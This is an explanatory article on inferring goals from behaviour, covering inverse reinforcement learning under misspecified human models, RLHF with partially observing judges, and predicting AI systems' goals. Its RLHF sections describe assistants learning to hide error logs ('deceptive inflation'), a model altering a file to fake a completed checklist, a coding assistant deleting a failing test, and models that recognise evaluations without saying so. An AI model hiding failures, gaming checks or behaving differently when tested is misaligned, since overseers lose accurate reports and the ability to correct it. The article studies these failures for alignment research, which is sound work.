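| Maximum causal entropy | No simple rule | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |

(In the *maximum causal entropy* model, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random.)

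A wrong β is harmless because the noisy rationality formula contains only the product β × Q. Halving β and doubling every reward leaves that product unchanged in every state, so the observer recovers the true rewards multiplied by a constant.

Noisy rationality can be quite wrong about how people choose and still meet the looser standard. If a customer prefers salad but gives in to temptation at 4 lunches in 10, they still choose salad most often, so the observer gets the preference right. If they give in at 8 lunches in 10, the observer gets it wrong. An observer that meets the standard can still misjudge second choices. Suppose salad is worth 3 to someone, soup 2 and cake 0, and temptation leads them to choose salad at 50 per cent of lunches, cake at 30 and soup at 20. The observer correctly ranks salad first but ranks cake above soup, and will bring the wrong dish when the salad runs out.

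The most fragile assumption is that the agent always chooses perfectly. An observer who assumes this must treat every action the agent takes as one of the best available, so a single mistake by the agent changes the inferred goal.

### A slightly wrong discount rate

With each of these models, any error in the discount factor γ or in the probabilities of where actions lead can make the observer infer the wrong reward function. Suppose an agent uses γ = 0.9 and the observer thinks it uses 0.95. If we take any reward function that fits the behaviour, add 9.5 points for entering a corridor and subtract 10 for the next step, the two changes cancel at 0.95, so the observer considers the altered function an equally good explanation. At 0.9 the later loss is worth only 9, so the altered function adds a net half point for entering the corridor.

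Half a point may not matter, but the observer could just as well add 9,500 and subtract 10,000. These changes still cancel at a discount factor of 0.95, but at 0.9 they make the corridor worth an extra 500, which could outweigh everything the agent cares about. If the two discount factors are closer together, larger changes have the same effect. A wrong belief about chance causes the same problem. A bonus of 1,000 for heads and a penalty of 1,000 for tails cancel if the coin is fair, but are worth 200 on average if it lands heads 60 per cent of the time.

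In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct γ would give a nearly correct reward function. Their method could not test this, because it only classified two reward functions as equivalent or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between reward functions. They remove whatever cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as reward changes that cancel out, scale what is left to a length of 1, and halve the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. The distance between any goal and indifference among all policies is 0.5. In the choice between cake and salad, the wrong β gives an error of 0, and leaving out the temptation gives an error of 1.

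The distance between the inferred reward function and the true one limits, up to a constant factor, how much a helper can lose by acting on the inferred one. A model is *ε-robust* to an error if, despite the error, this distance is never more than ε.

On this measure, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 when γ is wrong, however small the error, as long as actions affect what happens next. The same holds for errors in the probabilities of where actions lead. The presumption about γ is therefore false in the worst case, which matters because published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

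Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious. With β = 1, someone who values cake 0.01 more than salad takes it at 50.25 per cent of lunches, and someone with the opposite preference takes it at 49.75 per cent, so opposite goals produce almost identical policies. An observer would need about 160,000 lunches before the first customer's choices differed from a coin toss by two standard errors, and an unmodelled habit that shifted those choices half a percentage point towards salad would still reverse the conclusion. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards has this weakness.

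These are all worst cases. The nearly indifferent customer loses only 0.01 by getting the wrong dish, but the measure does not reflect this because it scales every reward function to the same length. An observer who expects rewards to be simple or modest in size has no reason to add 9,500 points to a corridor. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such reward functions could avoid some of the negative results, as long as the observer keeps the true one. In an extreme case, where the observer knows that only one step in the task carries any reward, a wrong γ does no harm.

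### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also begins with a negative result. In its set-up, the reward function depends on one or more unknown numbers, θ, and the observer chooses the θ that makes the observed actions most likely. The paper measures the error in the observer's model of the agent by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities. The divergence is zero for a perfect match, and about 0.026 if the model gives a probability of 70 per cent to something that happens 80 per cent of the time.

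Hong and colleagues construct an agent that almost matches the model and still misleads the observer completely. In their example, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and prefers low numbers if θ is near 0 and high ones if θ is near 1. The real agent has θ near 0 and behaves as the model predicts, except that it picks numbers in a tiny interval next to 1 a billion times more often than predicted. If the interval is a trillionth wide, these picks still make up fewer than 1 in 1,000, so the divergence between the agent and the model is small. But if the only pick the observer sees comes from that interval, the observer will conclude that θ is near 1. They prove that such an agent exists for any task with continuous actions, any set of data and any assumed model.

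They consider this unlikely in practice, since the agent's quirk has to fall on exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. Under a further condition, they prove that small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward:

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / c) × (average divergence)

The divergence is averaged over the states the agent visits, and c measures how sharply the probability of an action falls as θ moves away from the value that best fits that action. With c = 0.5 and an average divergence of 0.026, the typical error in θ is at most about 0.32.

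The condition, called *strong log-concavity*, must hold for both the agent and the model. Roughly, if raising θ makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues also give a small navigation task that violates the condition, where moving up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. An observer who sees the agent move up there could infer either a low or a high θ, and a slight change in the model could change which one the observer infers.

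In the canteen example, if the customer really prefers salad by 1 point, noisy rationality predicts cake at 27 per cent of lunches, but the customer takes it at 80 per cent. The divergence is 0.61, so the theorem's bound permits a large error. The observer can't notice this, because the divergence compares the model with the agent at the true θ, which the observer doesn't know, and the model fits the choices perfectly at the wrong θ.

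Hong and colleagues show that the divergence shrinks in proportion to the size of the bias when the bias is either a false belief about where actions lead or *myopia*, which they model as too low a discount factor. Their bounds on the divergence are loose for far-sighted agents. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is about 7.3, more than ten times the divergence in the canteen.

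Their experimental results look much better than these bounds. In three grid worlds, a simulated agent could head past lava to a distant goal of unknown value or take a nearby reward of 1. It went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. Some agents underestimated this risk and others were myopic. In both cases, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The pattern was similar in Lunar Lander, where the unknown was the position of the landing pad. The simulated players there either misjudged the engines or had not finished learning the game.

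Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to allow too little for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the observer's model changed steadily from a near-optimal player towards the imitation, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but in practice researchers improve their models by guesswork, because they don't have a correct model to move towards.

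A slightly wrong γ can be harmless here and ruinous in Skalse and Abate's theorem mostly because the two teams let the observer consider different sets of reward functions. When the only unknown is the value of a goal or the position of a pad, the observer can't infer a reward function with a cancelling bonus in a corridor. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single θ fits best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the parameters enormously without changing the ranking of policies, and two reward functions whose values are all tiny can be close together yet rank policies in opposite orders.

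A better model of the agent should give a better answer to a narrow question, such as which pad a pilot is aiming for. This is much less safe to assume for an open question about everything someone values. Even in the narrow case, Hong and colleagues bound only the error in the inferred rewards, because a small error can cause a large loss in a new environment.

### Options the agent did not have

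An observer can also be wrong about what the agent could have done. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if a person doesn't take an option they never had, the observer may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid it.

Suppose fruit is worth 3 to a customer, salad 1 and cake 0, but the fruit sells out every day before the customer arrives. The customer takes salad 73 per cent of the time and cake the rest. An observer who thinks fruit was available would expect the customer to choose it at about 21 per cent of lunches even if it were worth no more than cake. After 100 lunches without fruit, the observer will be practically certain that the customer likes fruit least, though it is their favourite. The observer still estimates the value of salad relative to cake correctly, because under noisy rationality the ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on the values of those two options.

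Overlooking an option available to the agent can be just as misleading. An office worker who never buys coffee for £3 may dislike coffee, or may have a free machine down the corridor. Skalse and Abate cite research by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic.

It helps if the observer admits some doubt about whether fruit is available. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that the customer is equally likely to love or hate fruit, and allows a 5 per cent chance that fruit is always sold out. However many lunches the customer eats without fruit, the probability that the customer loves it settles at about 5 per cent instead of falling to zero. That may be enough to make the observer check whether the counter has any fruit.

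### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

An agent's mistakes can be useful to an observer who has the right model of the agent. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of work by Chan, Critch and Dragan, an observer who knows what kind of irrationality a person has can infer that person's rewards better than those of someone who chooses optimally.

In the simplest case, an agent's random mistakes show how strong its preferences are. A customer who always chooses the better dish takes salad every day, whether they slightly prefer it or love it. A customer who sometimes chooses wrongly at random might take it 60 per cent of the time if they slightly prefer it and 95 per cent if they love it. An observer who correctly assumes noisy rationality can therefore recover the ranking of all policies, while one who correctly assumes perfect choice cannot.

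Systematic mistakes can also reveal how much an agent values its options, if the observer models the mistakes correctly. Suppose a patient agent always walks to the red exit of a maze, no matter how much further away it is than the blue one. The observer learns only that red is worth more. A myopic agent, for whom each step of delay removes a quarter of a reward's value, instead chooses red when red is two steps further away than blue, and blue when red is four steps further. An observer who knows about the myopia can work out that red is worth between 1.78 and 3.16 times as much as blue. An observer who assumes the agent is patient sees two contradictory choices and has to treat one of them as noise.

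The advantage therefore goes only to an observer with the right model of the bias.

### Learning the bias from data

An observer could try to learn the bias instead of guessing it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to plan as a simulated person does, using the person's behaviour in many similar tasks. Any goal fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary, so they had to add an assumption, and they tried two. In one version, the observer knows the rewards in some tasks, learns the planner from those, and infers the rewards in the rest. In the other, the observer knows no rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal, so the network starts as a good planner and then adjusts to fit the behaviour.

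Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss was larger than the gain. Hong and colleagues conclude that learning biases is difficult without prior knowledge. Better networks might reduce the loss in accuracy, but the method would still need one of the two assumptions.

### How rational should the observer assume the agent is?

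A wrong β is harmless with unlimited data, but real observers have little data and usually start with some expectation about how large the rewards are. Suppose a customer is equally likely to prefer cake or salad, in either case by 1 point. After seeing the customer take cake once, an observer who assumes β = 1 will be 73 per cent sure that the customer prefers cake, while one who assumes β = 5 will be 99.3 per cent sure.

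An observer who overestimates the customer's rationality can jump to the wrong conclusion. When β is really 1, a customer who prefers salad takes cake at the first lunch 27 per cent of the time, and an observer who assumed 5 is then almost certain that the customer prefers cake. Underestimating rationality usually just delays the inference. When β is really 5, an observer who assumes 1 needs five matching choices instead of one to reach 99.3 per cent certainty.

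In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in grid worlds. They simulated agents with four values of β, from almost random to almost optimal, and had their program learn from each agent while assuming each of the four values in turn. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With little data, the program did best when it underestimated how rational the agent was. Overall, a slight underestimate did less harm than an overestimate, though the size of the effect depended on the amount of data. The test measured how much probability the program gave to the best action, so it does not directly show how accurate the inferred rewards were.

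### Modelling biases, learning them or staying cautious

The case for modelling biases explicitly is that it gives the best results when the model is right, and Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that a partly right model is better than none when the question is narrow. But it is hard to know which bias to include.

Learning the agent's bias suits settings where the observer can give the agent tasks with known goals. Reddy and colleagues did this with the game Lunar Lander, where everyone agrees on what counts as a landing. No observer can set tasks with known goals that cover a person's whole life, and the biases someone shows in a game may not carry over to their other decisions.

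It is easy to model an agent's mistakes as random noise, and by Skalse and Abate's looser standard this is good enough when the agent chooses the best action more often than any other in every state. A commuter choosing a route to work plausibly meets that condition, but a smoker who wants to quit probably doesn't.

Caution usually means choosing a plan that works reasonably well under every reward function the observer still considers plausible. Bajgar and colleagues tested a version that plans for the worst tenth of cases. With their most accurate method of inference, this version raised the return in those cases by about 4 per cent and lowered the average return by about 4 per cent. The observer also has to estimate its uncertainty accurately. In the same tests, an older program's 90 per cent ranges contained the true reward only 52 per cent of the time, even though its model of the agent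 was correct.

Allowing for noise and planning cautiously is still not enough in the canteen example. After 1,000 lunches, an observer who allows only for noise has all but ruled out that the customer prefers salad, so a cautious plan ignores that possibility. The observer needs to doubt its model of the customer as well as the rewards. If it initially gives a 10 per cent chance to a model in which temptation explains the choices equally well, that chance will still be 10 per cent after 1,000 lunches, which is a good reason to ask the customer before ordering. This compromise requires explicit models of bias, but the observer only has to treat them as possible. Skalse and Abate likewise recommend examining inferred rewards carefully before using them, combining behaviour with other sources of data, and choosing plans that limit side effects in case the rewards are wrong.

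## What if the people who judge an AI system see less than it does?

AI developers often ask people what they prefer instead of inferring it from everyday behaviour. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person sees two outputs of an AI system, such as two answers to the same question, and picks the one they prefer. The training process estimates a reward function from many such choices, then adjusts the system so that its outputs score higher on that function. Developers have used RLHF or its variants to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

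Training an AI system on human comparisons is still goal inference: the training process is the observer, the human judge is the agent, and each comparison is a piece of the judge's behaviour. Training usually relies on the assumption that the judge is noisily rational. If this is true and the judge sees everything the system did, enough comparisons will determine the best policy.

People who judge an AI system often miss part of what happened. A chatbot may read web pages that its user never opens, and a coding assistant may run hundreds of commands in the background. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. The judges watched a video and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rated the wrong behaviour highly.

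### Judging by what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a judge who sees part of what the system did and forms a belief about the rest. The probability that this judge prefers output A to output B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (E(A) − E(B))))

E(A) = Σₕ P(h | what the judge saw of A) × G(h)

Here h is a course of events that might have produced what the judge saw, and G(h) is its *return*, the total reward it earns by the judge's own standards. E(A) is therefore the return the judge expects for A, given their beliefs. The formula does not include A's true return. Ordinary RLHF assumes the true return is in the formula, so the reward function it learns measures how good an output looks to the judge.

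### The hidden error message

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs a graphics card driver. This always works and is worth 1. The assistant can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. Half the time this succeeds and adds 10, and otherwise it fails and subtracts 5. The judge sees only the log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log, but a failure hidden this way subtracts 6 because the judge dislikes concealment.

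If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. A judge who thinks these equally likely will value the log at the average, −2, whichever happened.

| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Return the judge expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed openly | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
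| CUDA failed and the assistant hid it | One success | −5 | −2 |
| The assistant stopped after the driver | One success | 1 | −2 |

An assistant that always logs its errors earns 3.5 on average, or (11 − 4) / 2, and the judge estimates this correctly. An assistant that hides them earns only 3, but the judge believes it earns 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide its errors, although the judge would rather see them.

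Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it if it makes the judge overestimate its returns by more on average than the best policy does, and also looks better overall than the best policy. Here the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5.

A more suspicious judge would prevent this. If the judge thinks that more than 83 per cent of logs with one success have a hidden failure, the judge will rate an open failure above a hidden one. A judge who knew that this assistant always tries CUDA and hides its failures would value such a log correctly, at −5. But people who compare outputs rarely know the policy that produced them.

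Suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 1 time in 10, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver, for a reward of 1. A judge who is 90 per cent sure that a log with one success hides a failure will value this at −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging has an average reward of −2.5, and the judge values it correctly because the log shows whether the installation failed. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail.

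*Overjustification* occurs when a policy reduces how much the judge underestimates its return on average, but earns a lower return than the best policy. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove a result for cases where what happened fully determines what the judge sees. If RLHF produces a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy does not look best to the judge, then the policy it produces must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Both failures occur in a second example, where the NumPy package leaves no message when it installs successfully. If the judge is 90 per cent sure that silence means success, the assistant learns never to try installing it.

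These examples are tiny and the judges in them are simulated, but similar things have happened with language models. Lang and Forré cite one experiment in which a model altered a file to convince a simulated judge that it had completed a checklist. In another, models misled people with little time or expertise into thinking the models' answers and programs were better than they were.

### What known beliefs can and cannot fix

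If the training process is given the judge's beliefs after each log, it can look for returns that, averaged over those beliefs, explain the judge's choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated versions of the installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the judge's choices did not fully determine the returns in that case.

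The correction failed in the example with the hidden error message. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the judge's choices reveal only the average value of these two kinds of success. Suppose the judge, on seeing such a log, thinks both are equally likely. Each success really adds 10, but the judge would make the same choices if a success added 110 with errors suppressed and subtracted 90 without. An assistant trained on those values would always suppress errors.

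More comparisons cannot rule this out. Two return functions lead to the same choices if the difference between them averages to the same number under every belief the judge might form. If the difference is a constant, it is harmless, because adding a constant to every return leaves the best policy unchanged. Lang and colleagues call the remaining differences the *ambiguity*. Because of it, a return function that fits the judge's choices can still lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does.

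The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Rewards add up from step to step, so the training process can work out the value of stopping early from other logs, where the judge can tell for certain what happened. The only remaining unknown is the value of a silent installation, which the training process can work out from the judge's opinion of the silent log.

Training does not require a perfect model of the judge's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. The guarantee is weaker when the judge's beliefs barely distinguish one outcome from another.

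### Human belief models

Real judges don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of commands. Lang and Forré assume instead that a judge thinks in *features*, such as whether a program works and whether it is safe. A *human belief model* lists these features and specifies how strongly each one is present in everything the system might do, and how strongly the judge believes it to be present in whatever they see. It can also include known limits on how the judge might value the features. For simplicity, the judge gives ratings here instead of making comparisons:

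rating = sum over features of (believed strength × value)

true return = sum over features of (actual strength × value)

The two formulas use the same values. If the training process can infer those values from the ratings, it can apply them to what the system actually did.

For example, suppose a program writes children's stories for Alice, and four features matter to her: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She rates four stories:

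| Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The second and fourth stories together imply that non-linear storytelling is worth 2 to Alice and moral lessons −1. The other two stories then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. Four ratings are enough to predict how much she would enjoy any story.

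Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the ratings determine the true return of everything the system might do. A model is complete whenever every real combination of features can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the combinations the judge believes they have seen. Alice's stories meet this condition.

If a code reviewer never notices security vulnerabilities, their ratings give no information about how much they dislike them, so a reward function that favours vulnerable code fits the ratings as well as one that penalises it. But if another reviewer gives 3 to a working program that looks safe and −5 to a similar program in which they spot a vulnerability, a vulnerability must be worth −8 to them. If the training process has a record of a vulnerability that this reviewer missed in the first program, it can correct that program's value from 3 to −5. Training can therefore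 correct for problems that judges miss, as long as they sometimes recognise each kind.

### A model that covers the true one

In practice nobody has a list of the features a judge uses. Lang and Forré show that a different list may be enough. A belief model *covers* the judge's true model if it can reproduce both the judge's ratings and the true returns, whatever values the judge attaches to the true features. If the covering model is also complete, any values that fit the ratings in that model will give the right returns, even though its features are not the judge's own. However, a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and may leave more.

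They illustrate this with a robot hand that has to press a button in a grid of four squares. The judge sees the grid only from the side and doesn't care which way round it is. The training process could treat every arrangement of hand and button as a separate feature, which covers the judge's model. But it could then add 1 to the value of pressing in one arrangement and subtract 1 in its mirror image. The two arrangements look identical from the side, so the ratings would stay the same but the returns would be wrong. If the training process also assumes that mirror images have equal value, the ambiguity disappears.

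### Trusting some judgements less than others

Judges can make mistakes even when they see everything. In the Linda problem, people read that Linda studied philosophy and was deeply concerned about discrimination. They then say which is more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, but it can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

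Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each judgement its own β. A language model acts as a bias detector. It reads the question, the two answers and the judge's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The training process then sets:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

θ is the probability of bias at which β falls to a half, and k determines how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice that the detector rates as 90 per cent likely to be biased gets a β of about 0.02, and one rated as 10 per cent likely gets about 0.98. The detector assesses the chosen answer as well as the question, so someone who answers the Linda problem correctly keeps a high β.

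Lowering β for every judgement at once would not help, for the same reason it doesn't help with the cake and salad. If three judges fall for a bias and one does not, the three outweigh the one at any shared β. With separate values, the inference favours the right answer as long as the β of the biased judgements is less than a third of the β of the sound one. But if every judge makes the same mistake, all the judgements favour the wrong answer, however low their β.

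Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions with known right answers. The smaller has 205 questions on eight biases, including the conjunction fallacy of the Linda problem, the gambler's fallacy, anchoring and sunk costs. The larger has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases. The researchers simulated the judges by marking the biased answer as the preferred one in a fixed share of cases, usually three out of four.

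The table shows how often a language model chose the right answer to the larger set's test questions after training. Before training, it did so 42.4 per cent of the time.

| Biased choices for each sound one | β fixed at 1 | β varies with the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β and random values did no better. On the smaller set, the varying β gave 49.2 per cent, compared with 9 to 10 per cent for the fixed values. With only 21 test questions, though, its advantage over the untrained model was not statistically significant. A second language model improved from 45.8 to 60 per cent on the larger set. Training on the larger set did not significantly change the first model's score on a general test of truthfulness.

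The result depends heavily on how well the detector recognises each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, varying β raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most 1 point.

On the larger set, the detector got certain biases backwards, and Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse these errors. They also chose k and θ to separate right answers from biased ones. This is reasonable for questions about probability, where everyone can agree on the right answer. It is less clear what could serve as the right answer when a judge compares two poems or two pieces of advice. What counts as a bias is a normative assumption, which here comes from the detector and its labelled examples. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk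 of paternalism when a language model overrides what people say they prefer.

Adjusting β also doesn't correct for missing information, because a judge who prefers a clean log to one with an error message may be reasoning well from what they saw.

### Where could a belief model come from?

Lang and colleagues' method of correcting for judges' beliefs requires a model of what a judge would believe after every possible observation. Nobody has such a model for real judges, and these beliefs differ from one person to the next. Lang and Forré introduced covering models because they accept that the true belief model is unknown in practice.

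They suggest building a covering model from a large neural network. Many human concepts seem to correspond to simple patterns in such a network's internal activity, and these patterns could serve as the features. One copy of the network would read the full record of what the system did, and its activity would represent the features actually present. A second copy would read only what the judge saw, and its activity would represent the judge's beliefs. Training would find the values that reproduce the judge's ratings when applied to the second copy's features, then apply those values to the first copy's features.

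This might work if the judge only lacks information that the network also lacks when given the same observations. If the judge also lacks skill, the second copy has to share the judge's blind spots. Lang and Forré propose telling it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a version of the network from earlier in training, when it was less capable. They have not tested any of their proposal, and they call this its most speculative part because a network can imitate what people say without representing the world internally as they do.

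*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang that uses people's judgements to infer both the reward function and their beliefs about how the environment works. It allows for these beliefs being mistaken. As with other agents, beliefs and values can explain the same choices, so such a method needs further assumptions to separate the two.

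Dandekar and colleagues study a different belief, the judge's belief about how capable the system will be after training. Suppose a judge compares a car that takes a short road along a cliff with one that takes a longer, safer road. The cliff road is better if the car will always drive perfectly and much worse if it won't. In their model, the judge's preference depends on how good each action would be if the system then behaved as the judge expects.

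An experiment tested whether such beliefs affect real judges. Some participants first watched a video of a self-driving car overtaking safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw neither. All of them then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious car more often than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015).

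The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash made the more cautious choices 31 percentage points more often than the other person did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, with most of the rest excluded for failing attention checks, and used only the answers that people gave with the highest confidence. The study shows that beliefs about a system can change people's judgements of it, but it does not estimate what any particular judge believed.

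In simulations, it usually but not always helped if the judge had correct beliefs about the system's abilities. When the trained system made random moves half the time in a grid with cliffs, its average return was −7.36 if the judge expected this and −8.45 if the judge expected perfect play. When it made random moves 10 per cent of the time, its return was higher if the judge expected perfect play (3.11) than if the judge expected the random moves (1.47).

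A developer can try to correct judges' beliefs instead of modelling them. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling judges about the system's known limitations and showing them how it currently behaves before they compare its outputs. The examples have to be representative, because a developer could otherwise use them to hide failures and steer the judgements. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements that are easy to collect with a few that are harder to collect, from people who have seen everything, or letting judges question the system about what it did. Questions help only if the system's answers are true, and a judge who cannot see what happened can't easily check them.

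## What does an AI system's behaviour show about its goals?

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, and the assistant deletes the test that exposes it. The assistant may be after a clean test report, which is a different goal from the user's. It may wrongly believe that the test is out of date. Or it may be unable to fix the bug, and have removed the test for want of anything better to do. The user sees the same deletion in each case, but should expect different behaviour later:

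| Cause | The user explains that the test is still needed | The next bug is easy to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Different goal | The assistant looks for another way to get a clean report | It deletes the test if that is quicker |
| Wrong belief | It fixes the bug | It deletes the test if it thinks that one is out of date too |
| Lack of ability | It still can't fix the bug | It fixes the bug |

Here the user can try both and see. It is harder to predict what a system will do in a situation where nobody has watched it.

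### Predicting a system in a new environment

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can predict about an AI system when its goal is known. They assume the system always takes the action it expects to be best, so the ambiguity between planners and rewards does not arise. The observer doesn't know the system's *world model*, its picture of what causes what. The observer knows only that the system is *grounded* in its training environment, meaning that it correctly predicts what each of its actions would lead to there.

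In their example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments A and B, and its goal is to maximise the number of patients who recover. In the training environment, 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. Of these, all recover with B and half with A. A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives all of them good blood pressure.

B seems the obvious choice. But the other 60 per cent of patients had poor blood pressure in training, and the data don't show how they would respond if a drug improved it. They may differ from the rest in some hidden way, such as fitness, that affects both blood pressure and recovery. Two world models can therefore agree about everything in the training environment and disagree about the new one:

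| World model | Recover with A and the drug | Recover with B and the drug | System chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | B |
| Second | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer can rule out an action only if some other action is better even when the observer makes the least favourable assumptions. Let z be the condition that the new environment imposes, in this case good blood pressure. When the result is either success or failure, the system will never choose action d* if there is another action d for which:

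P(success and z | d) − (P(success and z | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*)) > 0

All these probabilities come from the training environment. The first term assumes that d fails for everyone who did not have z in training, and the bracket assumes that d* succeeds for all of them. (The full theorem also covers graded results and whatever the system observes before it acts.)

With the drug, then, A could cure anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent of patients, and B from 40 to 100 per cent. Bellot and colleagues call the system's own estimate of the difference between these cure rates its *preference gap*. The gap in favour of B could be as low as −0.4 (0.4 − 0.8), and the gap in favour of A as low as −0.8 (0.2 − 1). The observer can rule out a treatment only if the lowest possible gap in favour of the other is above zero, so neither can be ruled out here. If more than two thirds of the training patients had had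 good blood pressure, the same recovery rates would have ruled out A.

Weaker assumptions lower the limits further. If the system's beliefs about the training environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the limits fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. The system may also have learned its own notion of health. If that notion agrees with the real one for at least 90 per cent of truly healthy patients, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If there is no known link between the two notions, both limits are −1, the same as if the observer had seen nothing.

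Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer also can't rule out any action, whatever the training data, if the only information about the new environment is that blood pressure will work differently there in some unspecified way. They prove a similar result about fairness, that a system's behaviour in training can't show whether it believes its decisions would turn out the same or very differently for people from another group.

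These results describe what can be proved from the data alone, and an observer who knows more can infer more. An observer who knew that the system assumes no hidden link between blood pressure and recovery could conclude that the system expects B to cure everyone and A to cure half. Watching the system in several environments also narrows the range. A doctor might instead predict the system's behaviour from her own beliefs, as one can with a better-informed agent, but this fails if she knows something about the drug that the system doesn't.

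Many models now suspect that they are being tested, so an observer has to take that belief into account when interpreting their behaviour. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

### Measuring goals against ability

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may not be trying very hard, or it may be doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

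goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose that stacking blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model builds one of 16 cm when it could have built one of 17 cm. The model scores 0.5. A less able model that could build 16 cm at most would score 1 for the same tower.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks, which are between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but a typical measurement is off by about 10 per cent, so averaging several gives a better estimate. To test how well a model measures, Everitt and colleagues asked it for the height of a single block and recorded its error. They then simulated a builder that makes similar errors for every block and stacks the two that seem tallest. In the other tasks, the model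 has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build such towers while some of its actions go wrong and passages from Wikipedia interrupt it, or do all of this without being told the heights.

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since overtaken by newer systems. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but moved on after measuring each one once. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what it could have built.

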